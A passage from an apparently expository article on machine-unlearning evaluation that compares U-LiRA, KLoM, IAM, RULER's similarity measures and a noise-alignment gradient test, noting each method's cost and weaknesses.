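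$$\hat\varepsilon=\max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-p}{q},\;\log\frac{1-\delta-q}{p}\right\}.$$

Each increase of 0.5 in $\hat\varepsilon$ halves the photograph's points. The organisers averaged the points and lowered the average if the unlearned models were less accurate than the retrained ones on the retain set or on test data.

During the competition, the evaluation used 512 retrained models. The most thorough version uses 1,024 original and 1,024 retrained models for each of 20 repetitions, or about 41,000 training runs. Reusing models between repetitions gave similar rankings, but starting every unlearning run from a single original model underestimated one method. Repeating the evaluation for every deletion would defeat the purpose of unlearning. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that developers could instead test a method once and rely on the result later, but only if the method performs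 similarly on new forget sets.

U-LiRA, a membership test for unlearning, also works one example at a time. As Georgiev and colleagues describe it, the tester trains models on many random subsets, applies the unlearning method to each model, and checks whether the outputs on forgotten examples differ from those on examples that no model trained on. Cadet and colleagues used U-LiRA only on methods that had already passed a simpler membership test, because it takes much more computation. Even so, their whole benchmark involved more than 100,000 unlearned models.

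An unlearning method that turns every model into a random classifier passes U-LiRA, because such a classifier treats forgotten and unseen examples alike. To avoid this, Georgiev and colleagues introduced KLoM, the KL divergence of margins. For each example, it compares the distribution of margins in unlearned models with that in retrained models. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between two distributions' probabilities, and it is zero when they are identical. If both sets of margins are normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and their means are 1 apart, KLoM is 0.5. A random classifier scores badly because its margins differ from those of a working retrained model. Georgiev and colleagues calculate KLoM on forgotten, retained and unseen examples, and report the 95th percentile in each group because the average can be good even when some examples score badly.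 KLoM still requires enough retrained models to estimate a distribution for every forget set.

Wang and colleagues reduce this to as few as one extra model. Their method, Interpolated Approximate Measurement (IAM), uses the original model to represent full retention and a shadow model, trained without the point, to represent no retention, then estimates where the unlearned model lies between them. In a simplified example, suppose the original model gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the shadow model 0.60 and the unlearned model 0.75. The unlearned model is then 38 per cent of the way from no retention to full retention.

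On CIFAR-100, IAM with one shadow model was better than four membership tests at identifying images that had been exactly unlearned. None of those tests uses gradients, so the comparison doesn't show how IAM would do against a gradient norm. IAM's scale also stops at zero, so a model that overshoots when forgetting a point would get the same score as one that forgot it correctly.

Tests based on outputs can miss differences in a network's earlier layers. *RULER* (Cosma and Finke, 2026) therefore compares the vectors that networks compute just before their final layer. Its measure $M_2$ is the average similarity between the unlearned and retrained models' vectors for forgotten records, minus the median similarity for retained records. A negative value suggests that traces of the forgotten records remain. Computing $M_2$ requires one retrained model with the same starting weights as the original.

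They tested four unlearning methods on ten tables of data, removing 1, 5 or 10 per cent of the records. All four passed the usual output tests on average, but $M_2$ was significantly different from zero in 10 of the 12 combinations of method and forget-set size. But the differences were small and depended on comparing a mean with a median. In a simpler analysis, replacing the median with the mean cut the number of significant combinations from 12 to 3 and changed the sign of 5. Comparisons between independently retrained models did show that $M_2$ can reach zero.

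Cosma and Finke also propose a measure that needs no retraining, $M_4$. For each forgotten record, it finds the most similar retained record and ranks that similarity among the corresponding similarities for retained records. They treat the middle rank, 0.50, as a sign of successful removal. That target is questionable, because a forgotten record should resemble one that the model never saw, but the retained records were all in its training data. The measure also varied much more between datasets than between runs on the same dataset. On face-recognition models, no unlearning method they tried brought it back to 0.50.

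A gradient can supply its own reference if the tester prepares the data before training. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, introduced a test that adds random noise to the examples in the forget set and keeps a record of it. After unlearning, the tester checks whether the model's gradients still line up with that noise. As Sepahvand and colleagues describe the calculation, the score for $N$ examples is

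$$\frac1N\sum_{z}\frac{\xi_z^{\top}\nabla_x\ell(z)}{\|\nabla_x\ell(z)\|},$$

where $\xi_z$ is the noise added to example $z$ and $\nabla_x\ell(z)$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the clean input, not the weights.

If the model has no trace of the noise, the gradient is independent of it. With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the score then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt N$. For 1,000 images and the noise variance of 0.062 that Sepahvand and colleagues used, the score should be within about 0.015 of zero 95 per cent of the time. The tester therefore knows what value to expect without retraining. Rescaling the weights without changing the network's function doesn't affect the score, because the gradient with respect to the input depends only on that function.

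Pawelczyk and colleagues found that existing unlearning methods failed to remove this noise, and also failed against other kinds of poisoning, in which someone adds harmful examples to the training data. The 2025 conference version of their paper concludes that the methods so far offer limited benefit over retraining. A score near zero would be weaker evidence of success, since the model may have become worse in general, or may have forgotten the noise but kept other details of the image. The noise also has to be added before training, so the test can show whether a method works on prepared examples, but it can't check the deletion of a record that had no noise added.
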